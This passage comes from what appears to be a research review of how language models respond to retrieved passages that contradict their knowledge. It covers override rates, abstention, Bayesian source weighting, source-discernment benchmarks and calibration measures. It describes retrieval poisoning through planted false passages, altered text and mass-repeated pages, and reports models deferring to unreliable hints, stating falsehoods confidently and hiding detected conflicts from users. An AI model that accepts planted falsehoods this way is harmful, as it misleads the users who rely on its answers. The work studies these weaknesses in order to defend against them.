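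This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the models knew few of the answers about recent events and so had little to override. Adoption also rose from 82% under the neutral instruction to 90% and 93% under two further instructions to judge the passage's reliability, which allowed o4-mini to fall back on its own knowledge. This too counts against the explanation. A check for coherence and relevance cannot catch a well-written falsehood, and the model may give more weight to a passage that passes. Lai and Huang took 31 questions on which o4-mini had dropped a correct answer and asked it to state what it knew before answering. It gave the false answer again on 27, and its responses did not mention the earlier answer or any conflict.

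Jeripity Venkata found that newer models switched to false answers at far higher rates. The test used 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and gave the models a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter," instead of a passage. In one version, the prompt quoted the model's closed-book answer, stated the falsehood and repeated the question. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98% of the questions it had first answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93% and Llama 4 Maverick on 57%.

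An override rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a rate reported without its prompt means little. GPT-5.5's rate was three times GPT-5.1's under Jeripity Venkata's original prompt, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is three times as likely to accept false text in general. The prompt didn't suggest that the sentence might be false, and a person who read it and was asked who directed *Supercock* might also answer David Nutter, taking the question for a reading exercise. When the instruction changed to "use your own knowledge" and mentioned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on only 6% of 100 questions and Claude on 8%, while Llama 4 Maverick still followed it on 51% and DeepSeek V3 on 71%.

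Jeripity Venkata's results also suggest that models are less likely to abandon well-known facts. In another version of the experiment, the conversation showed the model's own answer as its previous reply, and the next message said that a new source disagreed. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer on 95% of the most obscure third of the questions and 71% of the best-known third, and Claude's figures were almost the same. Some of that difference must come from the models not knowing the answers, because these percentages include questions they had got wrong to begin with.

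Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five other recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They used hard multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept only those that every model answered correctly in at least 80% of attempts without a source text. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article, with references, supporting one wrong option. The prompt contained the article and the question but no advice on whether to trust the article or the model's own knowledge.

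The models usually chose the article's wrong answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like DeepSeek and Qwen, the two models with publicly available weights. All five did much better on FaithEval, an older test whose passages openly contradict common knowledge. This fits ClashEval's finding about implausible values. The samples were small, at most 25 questions per subject, so the differences between models are less certain than the overall result. But knowledge conflicts still cause errors in 2026 models, at least when the false text is well written and the prompt doesn't warn of it.

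### True and false passages together

Most of these tests supply one false text and nothing else, whereas a search usually returns several pages. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o replaced its correct answer with the false one in 38% of cases instead of 58%, and kept its correct answer in 54% instead of 36%. However, with the extra documents, Claude Opus accepted true text over its own error less often, in 78% of cases instead of 90%.

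In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) put 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. Each model then received three passages per question, of which none, one, two or all were false. The true passages came from a Wikipedia search, and Llama wrote the false ones. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

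| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Yigit-Sert calls these figures override rates, but they count every known answer that the model failed to repeat, whatever it answered instead. This explains how GPT-4o could lose 38% of its correct answers in the first row, where it saw no false text. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatic search left some noise or incomplete evidence in the clean passages. False text accounts for the increase after the first row, which is 19 percentage points, or 14 questions, for GPT-4o. Llama's rate appears to peak at two false passages, but that peak depends on a single question.

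The study's results on confidence support this reading of the first row. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer by hand as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). For both models, wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher on average when all three passages were false than when all were true. With one false passage, the difference was 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Llama. Since the scale ends at 2, wrong answers given with only true passages averaged at most about 0.4, so most of them were hedged. With true but unhelpful passages the models apparently became unsure of what they had known, and with false ones they stated the falsehood firmly. The study had no independent rater, and both models are old.

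### "Answer only from the context"

Many RAG systems tell the model to answer only from the documents supplied, to stop it from inventing things. For some tasks, this instruction is right. A lawyer who asks what a contract says about notice periods wants the contract's answer, even if most contracts say something else. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that conflicts between a text and the model's own knowledge do little damage on tasks that require little knowledge but considerable damage on those that require a lot, and that pushing a model to rely more on the text can help or harm depending on the task. According to Jeripity Venkata, GPT-5.2's accuracy in that work fell from 89% to 34% on tasks that called for the model's own knowledge when it also had a plausible conflicting text.

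The instruction also changes what a conflict test measures. If a model is told to use only a document and then repeats its false claim, the result shows that the model followed the instruction, not that it judged the document to be right. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the words "Based ONLY on the following document" led all five models to give the false answer almost every time, regardless of how well known the fact was. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 followed the text more often when the prompt demanded strict adherence than when it invited reasonable judgment. Under the looser prompt, GPT-4's own certainty had more effect on whether it followed the text.

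*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how the instruction affects a whole system. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. It received three passages per question, mostly about well-known facts, and a system prompt with instructions to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" or else reply "Not enough information". A program then altered the passages by simple rules, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Madrid, changing 13,000 miles to 3,000, or inserting "never" into a sentence about Barack Obama's presidency.

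| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers containing the false value | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 11% | 35% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 24% | 46% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15% | 63% |

The column for lost answers starts from the questions that the model answered correctly with clean passages, rather than closed-book, and counts abstentions as losses, so it doesn't measure how often retrieved text overrode the model's own knowledge. The false value appeared in at most a quarter of all answers. With three altered passages, the model lost most of its correct answers, but more often by declining to answer than by repeating the falsehood.

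The steady rise from row to row also needs some caution, because the rows contain different mixes of questions. The program could alter a passage only if it found a suitable name, number or verb. In the first row, the model abstained 31% of the time with unaltered passages, compared with 12% when Fasolino ran the whole set of questions with clean text. The test used only 37 different questions, and the margin of error for the last figure runs from 52% to 92%. The paper replaces an earlier version in which a programming error had put an altered passage into the supposedly clean baseline.

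Fasolino's control runs are more informative than the attack. The model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without retrieved text and 77.6% with clean retrieved passages. For example, it could name the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without retrieved text, but it replied "Not enough information" after a search missed the relevant page. Given three true passages on unrelated subjects, it abstained in all 147 runs, although it knew most of the answers.

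Under this instruction, the model relies on the retrieved text and hardly at all on its own knowledge. It abstains if the text lacks the answer, and if the text is false, little contradicts it. The gap of six percentage points is only approximate because the closed-book run had to use a different instruction. Questions about obscure or recent matters would probably have favored retrieval. Jeripity Venkata's result shows that larger models almost always follow such an instruction, but nobody in these studies ran Fasolino's full set of controls on a larger model.

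### Why abstention does not show detection

A model with permission to abstain may still repeat a false answer from a retrieved text. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to answer from the context and to abstain if it did not contain enough information. When Setiawan removed the passages with the answer and left only related ones, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When an otherwise normal passage contained a planted false answer, such as Anne Archer in place of the singer Tami Lynn, they answered 42%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name or value and 3% were correct. Telling the models to reason step by step before deciding reduced the share of questions answered only to 38%.

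The models were following the instruction, which asked whether the text contained enough information. A passage about Anne Archer contains enough information to name a singer, whether or not the name is correct. The models could seldom have checked such an answer themselves, because they answered only 12% of the questions correctly without a text. Setiawan's figures therefore provide little evidence about overrides, but they show that a test for missing evidence fails to catch false evidence.

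The models abstained on the other 58% of questions with a false passage, but these abstentions cannot all be counted as successes, because the models also abstained on about 21% of questions when all the passages were genuine and contained the answer. Abstention on false text was also much more common for questions that require the model to combine two passages. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often disrupts the chain of reasoning in these questions, which the models may detect as a local inconsistency rather than a factual error.

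Lai and Huang found the same with a stronger model. Under the checking instruction, GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92% to 63%, almost entirely because it abstained. On 186 questions it abstained when the passage was true and gave the planted answer when the passage was false, the opposite of what the check was meant to achieve. o4-mini did the same when asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021. It declined to answer from a true passage about the America First Caucus but accepted a false one about a "Freedom First Caucus".

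An answer that abstains can still repeat the falsehood. In Fasolino's runs, 58% of the answers that contained a planted value also declined to commit, typically by quoting the value and adding that the context was insufficient. A program that searches for phrases such as "not enough information" would count these answers as safe refusals, even though the user would still have read the false claim, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid.

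A response that mentions the conflict is better evidence that the model detected it. For example, the response may note that the document contradicts what the model would otherwise have answered. Luo and colleagues found such statements in only about a third of the multiple-choice responses, even though every prompt contained a conflict. Models that mentioned the conflict usually kept their correct answer, but some, particularly Gemini and Qwen, sometimes chose the false option anyway. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide by default, than in the explanation meant for the user.

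Luo and colleagues then moved from quiz questions to office tasks. In one, a user asked for help updating an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds and supplied an article that recommended draining the chest cavity of a patient who needed fluid removed from around the heart. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse such requests, while GPT-5.4 more often did the work and corrected the error. Across all five models, nearly all responses mentioned the conflict when the document was rated scientifically impossible, but only about a quarter did when it was rated consistent with established knowledge. The same five models supplied the plausibility ratings, so the relation is partly circular, because models are unlikely to question a document they take to be true. Even so, users got the fewest warnings about the errors they were least likely to notice.

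## How much weight a source deserves, and how much models give it

In most of the tests described so far, the prompt didn't name the author of the false text. Real search results usually come with a name, which should affect how much a model trusts them. A model that would answer 1986 for the Marley museum has good reason to reconsider if the Daily Gleaner gives another year, but little reason if an anonymous travel blog does. Probability theory specifies how much the model should reconsider, and several studies from 2026 show what models do in practice.

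### The weight that Bayes' rule assigns

Suppose a question has K possible answers, one of them correct, and a source names the correct one with probability r. This r is the source's reliability on that kind of question. Suppose also that when the source is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the K − 1 wrong answers. Now the source names an answer, X. If X is correct, the source had a probability of r of naming it. If X is wrong, the source had a probability of only (1 − r)/(K − 1) of naming X in particular. The ratio of these probabilities measures how strongly the source's statement favors X:

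ratio = r(K − 1) / (1 − r)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds of X by this ratio. (Odds are the probability that X is correct divided by the probability that it isn't, so 75% means odds of 3.) Researchers often use the natural logarithm of the odds, the *log-odds*, because the source's weight then becomes an amount to add:

rise in the log-odds of X = ln[r(K − 1) / (1 − r)]

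With four possible answers, a source that is right 25% of the time adds nothing, because it does no better than random guessing. A source that is right half the time adds 1.10 to the log odds of the answer it chooses, which triples the odds, and one that is right 90% of the time adds 3.30, which multiplies them by 27. Below 25%, the weight is negative, so an answer becomes less likely when the source chooses it.

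The same source can make a likely claim almost certain but leave an unlikely one in doubt. Suppose a model chooses among 1985, 1986, 1987 and 1988 for the museum, and gives 1986 a 70% chance and each other year 10%. If a source with 90% reliability names 1986, the odds of that year rise from 7:3 to 63:1, or a 98% chance. If it names 1987 instead, the odds of that year rise from 1:9 to 3:1, so the model should answer 1987 with 75% confidence rather than 90%. If the model had given 1987 only a 1% chance at first, the same source would raise it to 21%.

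A source that is right half the time would raise the probability of 1987 from 10% to 25%, and 1986 would remain the best answer at 58%. When a model divides its remaining probability evenly among the other answers, as here, it should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. Letting a source override the model's answer can therefore be sound reasoning. For example, a model that is 70% sure should follow a source that is right 90% of the time, even though this will sometimes make it give up a correct answer.

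The ratio depends heavily on the assumption that errors spread evenly. If 1987 were a common misconception that every mistaken source repeated, the ratio for a 90% reliable source would fall from 27 to 9. A planted page may deserve no weight at all. Thomas Germain would have ranked himself first among hot-dog-eating journalists whether or not it was true, so his ranking was no evidence either way.

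### Why copies count once

Two sources deserve their full combined weight only if their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't make the same error by the other more likely. If a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and two newspapers are each right 70% of the time, each independent "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Together they multiply the odds by 5.44 and raise the probability from 50% to 84%.

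Now suppose one newspaper reprints the other's article. It would have printed "yes" whether the article was right or wrong, so the reprint multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 70%, even after ten more reprints. Many real cases fall between copying and independent reporting. If the second newspaper reprints the article half the time and otherwise investigates for itself, two matching reports raise the probability to about 75%.

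A count of agreeing pages can therefore badly overstate the evidence. The Pravda network published millions of articles, but they came from one operation. Perplexity's "multiple credible reports" of Chinese military flights to Iran may all have come from a single rumor. Weighing such pages properly requires information about which ones were copied from which, and the pages often don't include it.

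### The dog study

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (October 2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues compared small models with the formula above. They tested versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3 with about two to three billion parameters on four-option exam questions, adding a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)" or attributing the hint to "my friend" or "my dog". The researchers chose the hinted option without regard to whether it was correct, let the models reason before answering, and repeated each question 200 or 500 times to measure how the hint changed the answers.

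The dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the named option by an average of 2.4 in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma. By the formula, a source would have to be right 79% of the time to deserve the weight it got in Qwen, and 73% in Gemma. One SmolLM3 answer included the line, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." A friend's opinion had almost the same effect as the dog's, and a professor's had a larger one, 3.9 in Qwen and 3.4 in Gemma.

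The models' behavior resembled Bayes' rule in one respect. The average rise in log-odds was the wrong size, but it was about the same whether a model had originally given the option a 10% or a 90% chance, as it should be for a source of fixed reliability.

Guo and colleagues then stated the reliability explicitly in the prompt, for Qwen and Gemma only. The prompt described an "independent predictor" that was correct with a given probability and otherwise chose among the three wrong options with equal probability. The table compares the average rise in log-odds with the rise under Bayes' rule.

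| Declared reliability | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rules the option out | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

If a predictor is never right, the option it names must be wrong. Yet Qwen chose the named option 79% of the time and Gemma 73%, compared with 49% without a hint. Qwen gave about the right weight to a predictor that was right 95% of the time, but far too much to the poor ones. Gemma gave nearly the same weight to every predictor, which was too much for the poor ones and too little for the best.

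These models may have failed to work out that a predictor who is always wrong still provides information. They could follow a plain denial, since the hint "A professor thinks the answer is not (C)" lowered the log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But difficulty with percentages can't be the whole explanation, because a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.4 in both models. Guo and colleagues also placed the professor's and the dog's hints in a mock web excerpt, after a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. The warning reduced the hints' effect by one to two units but left it between about 1.0 and 2.1.

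Guo and colleagues suggest that training that rewards a model for following hints could cause this. In a small artificial model they trained, equal rewards for following a useful source and a useless one gave the useless source considerable influence. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it operated in Qwen or Gemma. They also lacked the resources to run hundreds of repetitions per question on large models, so the results may not hold for the models most people use.

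### An audit of larger models

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested four larger models in September, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. Each model answered 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, first without any added text and then with a sentence saying that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. Three versions of the sentence described "a source that is correct" 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that each model changed to the named wrong option.

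| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate in the last column, which isn't necessarily the best one. Without a hint, the models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly, so a source that was right 90% of the time would usually be more reliable than their own answers. Gemma's steep rise may therefore be closer to Bayes' rule than GPT-5.4's nearly flat rates. GPT-5.4 would have been right to keep its answers if it was almost certain of them, but the audit didn't measure certainty. It also didn't include a 90% source that named the correct option, which would have shown whether the stated number affected GPT-5.4's answers at all. Ravikiran and Vohra say that these results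 establish neither excessive deference nor optimal trust.

Qwen's behavior is the hardest to defend, because it changed about a quarter of its correct answers no matter how reliable the source was said to be. The smallest rates in the table mean little, because any change to the prompt can sometimes change a model's answer, and the audit doesn't report how often that alone led to the same wrong option.

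The large Gemma also responded more to the stated number than the small Gemma in the dog study, which barely reacted. Size is a plausible reason, but the questions, prompts and use of reasoning also differed.

All four models switched answers more often when the prompt attributed the wrong option to "a subject expert", with no figure for reliability, than when it attributed the option to a source with a stated reliability of 90%. GPT-5.4, for example, switched 17.0% of the time for the expert and 9.6% for the 90% source. Overall, the models switched on 41.1% of their correct answers for the expert, compared with 12.5% when the prompt attributed the wrong option to "most people who saw this question".

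### Learn2Discern

Web pages don't come with accuracy ratings, so a model has to judge an outlet's reliability from the information it has. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this in July with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. It has 4,248 questions with numerical answers, taken from trivia sets, real search queries, World Bank statistics and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. One question is what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973.

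The researchers first asked a model the question. They then told it that a named news site had given a certain answer, and asked, "What do you think now?" The site's supposed answer was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They used 132 real news sites, divided equally among three levels of popularity and two of reliability, to separate the effects of popularity and reliability. The reliability scores combined several existing sets of ratings. They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models.

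Ashkinaze and colleagues judged the models by three rules, which they call axioms, each with its own measure:

- **Source discernment.** A model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. The size of the change is Δ = |P₁ − P₂|, where P₁ is the model's first answer and P₂ its second. The measure is the rank correlation between Δ and the site's reliability score. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.
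- **Truth discernment.** A model should change its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than its own answer was. The improvement is I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|, where T is the truth and C the claim. If a model answers that Africa has 50 countries, when it has 54, a source that gives 53 offers an improvement of 4 − 1 = 3, and a source that gives 40 offers 4 − 14 = −10. The measure is the rank correlation between Δ and I.
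- **Correct defense.** A model should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it. The measure is the share of such cases in which it does.

The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
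| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same claim, models shifted more when the claim came from the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. Models responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity, with a correlation of 0.07 against 0.03 for reliability. Both correlations are so low that the main finding is that the site's name mattered little, rather than that models favor popular sites.

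Larger and newer models generally did better on truth discernment and correct defense but not on source discernment. GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4o on truth discernment but below it on source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, while judging a site requires knowledge of that particular site, which training may not supply. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, came out in August 2025, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

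Ashkinaze and colleagues found that making a site's claim sound less like hearsay did not significantly change source discernment in GPT-4.1 Mini or GPT-5 Mini. They tested this because a model might reasonably discount a user's report that a newspaper gave some number, whichever newspaper it was. One version of the prompt told the model that it had searched the web and verified the site's answer, and another presented the claim as a search result.

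Models also made the best use of outside claims on the question sets they already answered well. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between initial accuracy and the ratio of good changes to bad ones was 0.58. The models were much more accurate about members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than about other countries. If this pattern holds for real searches, retrieval would help least on the subjects a model knows least about.

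The three rules don't all follow from Bayes' rule. A model can't directly follow the rule for truth discernment, because the rule depends on the correct answer, which the model isn't given. The measure therefore describes a good outcome rather than a method. Correct defense can also conflict with source discernment. A model that gives a 60% probability to an answer that happens to be correct should change it when a source that is right 90% of the time gives a different answer, but Learn2Discern would count the change as a failure.

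### What users say they want

To check whether users share these standards, Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American chatbot users, chosen to match the population by age and sex. Respondents read a plain description and an example of each rule, then rated their agreement from 1 to 9 and said how they would react if they learned that a chatbot broke the rule.

| Rule | Agreed | Would trust the chatbot less | Would use it less |
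|---|---|---|---|
| Source discernment | 96% | 83% | 84% |
| Truth discernment | 93% | 88% | 86% |
| Correct defense | 84% | 74% | 76% |

The figures for source discernment come from only 144 people, because the researchers found a flaw in the wording of that example and repeated the survey with new respondents.

The survey is good evidence that people like the idea of a chatbot that weighs its sources, but weaker evidence of how they would behave, since no respondent used a chatbot and noticed it failing to do this. The examples also made agreement easy. In the one for correct defense, respondents read that a chatbot had correctly answered that New York State has 62 counties and that a source wrongly gave 72. Few people would want the chatbot to switch to 72, but a real chatbot isn't told which number is right.

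### Misjudging a source and ignoring the judgment

A model could score poorly on source discernment because it can't identify reliable sites, or because it can but doesn't use that information when answering. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. They also instructed it to change its answer significantly for highly reliable sources, moderately for moderately reliable ones and minimally for the rest.

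The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the actual reliability scores, so they were partly accurate but wrong about many sites. With this prompt, source discernment reached 0.089, about three times the overall figure but still low. Replacing the actual scores with the models' own ratings raised the correlation between rating and change to 0.46. The models were therefore using their own ratings to some degree, and errors in those ratings account for much of the remaining shortfall.

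Ashkinaze and colleagues note that 0.46 is far below 1 and conclude that models also fail to apply their ratings. Their conclusion is probably right, but 1 is too strict a target. Even an ideal reasoner would change its answer by different amounts for equally reliable sources, depending on how sure it was and how far the claim was from its own answer. Still, the score of 0.46 shows that the measure can detect a model that takes account of sources, which makes the near-zero scores more convincing.

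The improvement can't be credited to the rating alone, because the same prompt also told the model how to use it. Three other prompts had mixed effects:

- An instruction to treat the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but models changed their answers too much and gave up more correct ones.
- An instruction to check first whether the original answer was correct improved correct defense.
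- An instruction to reason step by step improved two of the measures related to truth.

### Source types and repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models clearly prefer some sources to others, whereas Learn2Discern found almost no preference. The researchers showed 13 openly available models two tables about an invented person, place or thing, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. They compared each model's choices with and without labels that attributed the tables to invented sources: a government agency, a local newspaper, a named person or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505.

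Eleven of the 13 models preferred both the government agency and the newspaper to either kind of individual, and overall they favored government over newspapers. They also favored newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Such preferences may be reasonable starting points, but they are based on the type of source and its popularity, not on a record of accuracy. The results may differ from Learn2Discern's because a model can tell from the name "Civil Registry" alone that the source is a government office, whereas Learn2Discern's sources were all news sites, and a model had to know something about each one to tell them apart.

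Schuster and colleagues then set a government table against social media information in three ways and measured how many percentage points the extra material shifted the models' preference.

| Evidence against the government table | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 34 |
| The same table twice from the same account | 30 |
| One table with both accounts named above it | 6 |

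By the reasoning about copies, a table from one account should count once, however often it appears. Two accounts that reached the same answer independently should count for more, whether their answer appears in one table or two. Yet repeating a table was enough to make the models prefer social media to the government, even when one account had supplied both copies, while naming two accounts above a single table was not enough. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, not to how many sources supported it.

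Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues reduced it much further by retraining a small model. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which had to choose without step-by-step reasoning, so current models may resist repetition better. Anyone who publishes the same false text on many sites would benefit from this weakness.

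Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference agreed in direction with the model's behavior but was significantly stronger. In another 38, it was significantly in the opposite direction. A model's stated preference is therefore an unreliable guide to how much weight it gives each source in its answers.

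### Why reliability depends on the subject

The r in Bayes' rule is a source's reliability on a particular kind of question, and it can vary widely by topic. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A fixed ranking of newspapers above individuals would get that case wrong.

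*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how far models extend a source's record from one subject to another. The prompt described two men in an invented village who forecast each week whether the river level would go up or down. Over the twenty weeks listed, one man was right 18 times and the other 10. A model that takes these records at face value and starts from even odds should give 90% belief to a new forecast from the better forecaster and 50% to one from the other, a difference of 40 points. Across the six models, the difference ranged from 15.5 points (Llama 3.3 70B) to 41.1 points (Qwen3.5 27B). So models can use a source's record when it is in the prompt, even though the models in Learn2Discern made little use of what they knew about real outlets.

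Guan next had the forecasters endorse explanations of local events. When the explanation was natural, such as that goat pens had caused a summer fever, five of the six models believed it 18 to 30 points more if the better forecaster endorsed it. That difference seems too large, since skill at predicting a river is little evidence of knowledge about disease. For explanations that involved spirits, the difference was at most 6 points, partly because the models gave such claims almost no chance to begin with. Guan then asked the models to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist. This made the claims much more plausible to them, but four of those five models still favored the better forecaster more on natural explanations than on spiritual ones.

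How a prompt presents a record may also matter. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a total of heads and tails, then added new tosses to see how firmly the models held their estimates. Both forms contain the same evidence, so each should count as much as 64 new tosses. The list counted for 20 to 53 tosses, and the total for 9 to 151. When the models first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning, both forms counted for 58 to 67. Li and colleagues tested coins rather than sources, but models could easily give a list of an outlet's past claims a different weight from a summary of its accuracy.

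A single score per outlet hides differences between subjects. Suppose 80% of a site's claims are political and 20% are medical, and it is right on 95% of the political claims and 60% of the medical ones. Its overall reliability is 88%. On a yes-or-no medical question where both answers are equally likely beforehand, a model that used the overall figure would assign the site's answer a probability of 88% when it should assign 60%.

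Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They used only news sites because those cover many subjects, and they couldn't use ratings by subject because none exist on a large enough scale. But many of their questions were about things like the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984, and a news site's general rating is only a rough guide to whether it would get that number right. Some of the models' insensitivity to the ratings may therefore have been reasonable. The ratings also aren't probabilities. A site with a score of 0.7 isn't necessarily right 70% of the time, so neither a model nor a researcher can use the score directly in Bayes' rule.

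## What retrieved text does to a model's confidence

A model that repeats a false claim from a page does less harm if it also indicates that its answer may be wrong. A reader has more reason to check the answer if the model gives 1987 for the Marley museum with 60% confidence than with 98%. This only helps if the model's confidence falls when the page is doubtful.

### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

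A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence by averaging these probabilities over the answer. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.75 has a confidence of 88%. The calculation takes little compute, but many commercial products don't show the probabilities.

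The percentage a model gives for its confidence depends partly on things unrelated to correctness. In an experiment reported in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), researchers supplied answers and asked models to rate them. A correct answer in its standard form got 11 percentage points more confidence than the same answer under another name, but only 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models also rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user, largely regardless of whether it is right.

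Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 16 answers to each question. If 12 of the 16 answers are 1987, the model's confidence in that answer is 75%.

Most answers express confidence through hedging words such as "probably" or "I believe" rather than a number. Readers attach different probabilities to the same word, so Yeh, Dong and colleagues represent a sentence's confidence as a spread of values in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026). They estimate this spread with three language models that stand in for human readers.

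### Calibration error and AUROC

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n / N) · |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N the number overall. Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

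| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 25 points | 0.15 |
| 70% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 points | 0.02 |
| 50% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 5 points | 0.01 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.18, which means that confidence and accuracy differ by 18 percentage points on average. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a rule of thumb that an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory.

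A model that is right 65% of the time and gives every answer 65% confidence has a perfect ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't show users which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the table scores 0.57.

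The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81.

### Confidence in the reading and confidence in the page

Confidence that an answer matches the passage is separate from confidence that the passage is true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, connect the two in a formula:

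P(true) = P(supported) · P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) · P(true | unsupported)

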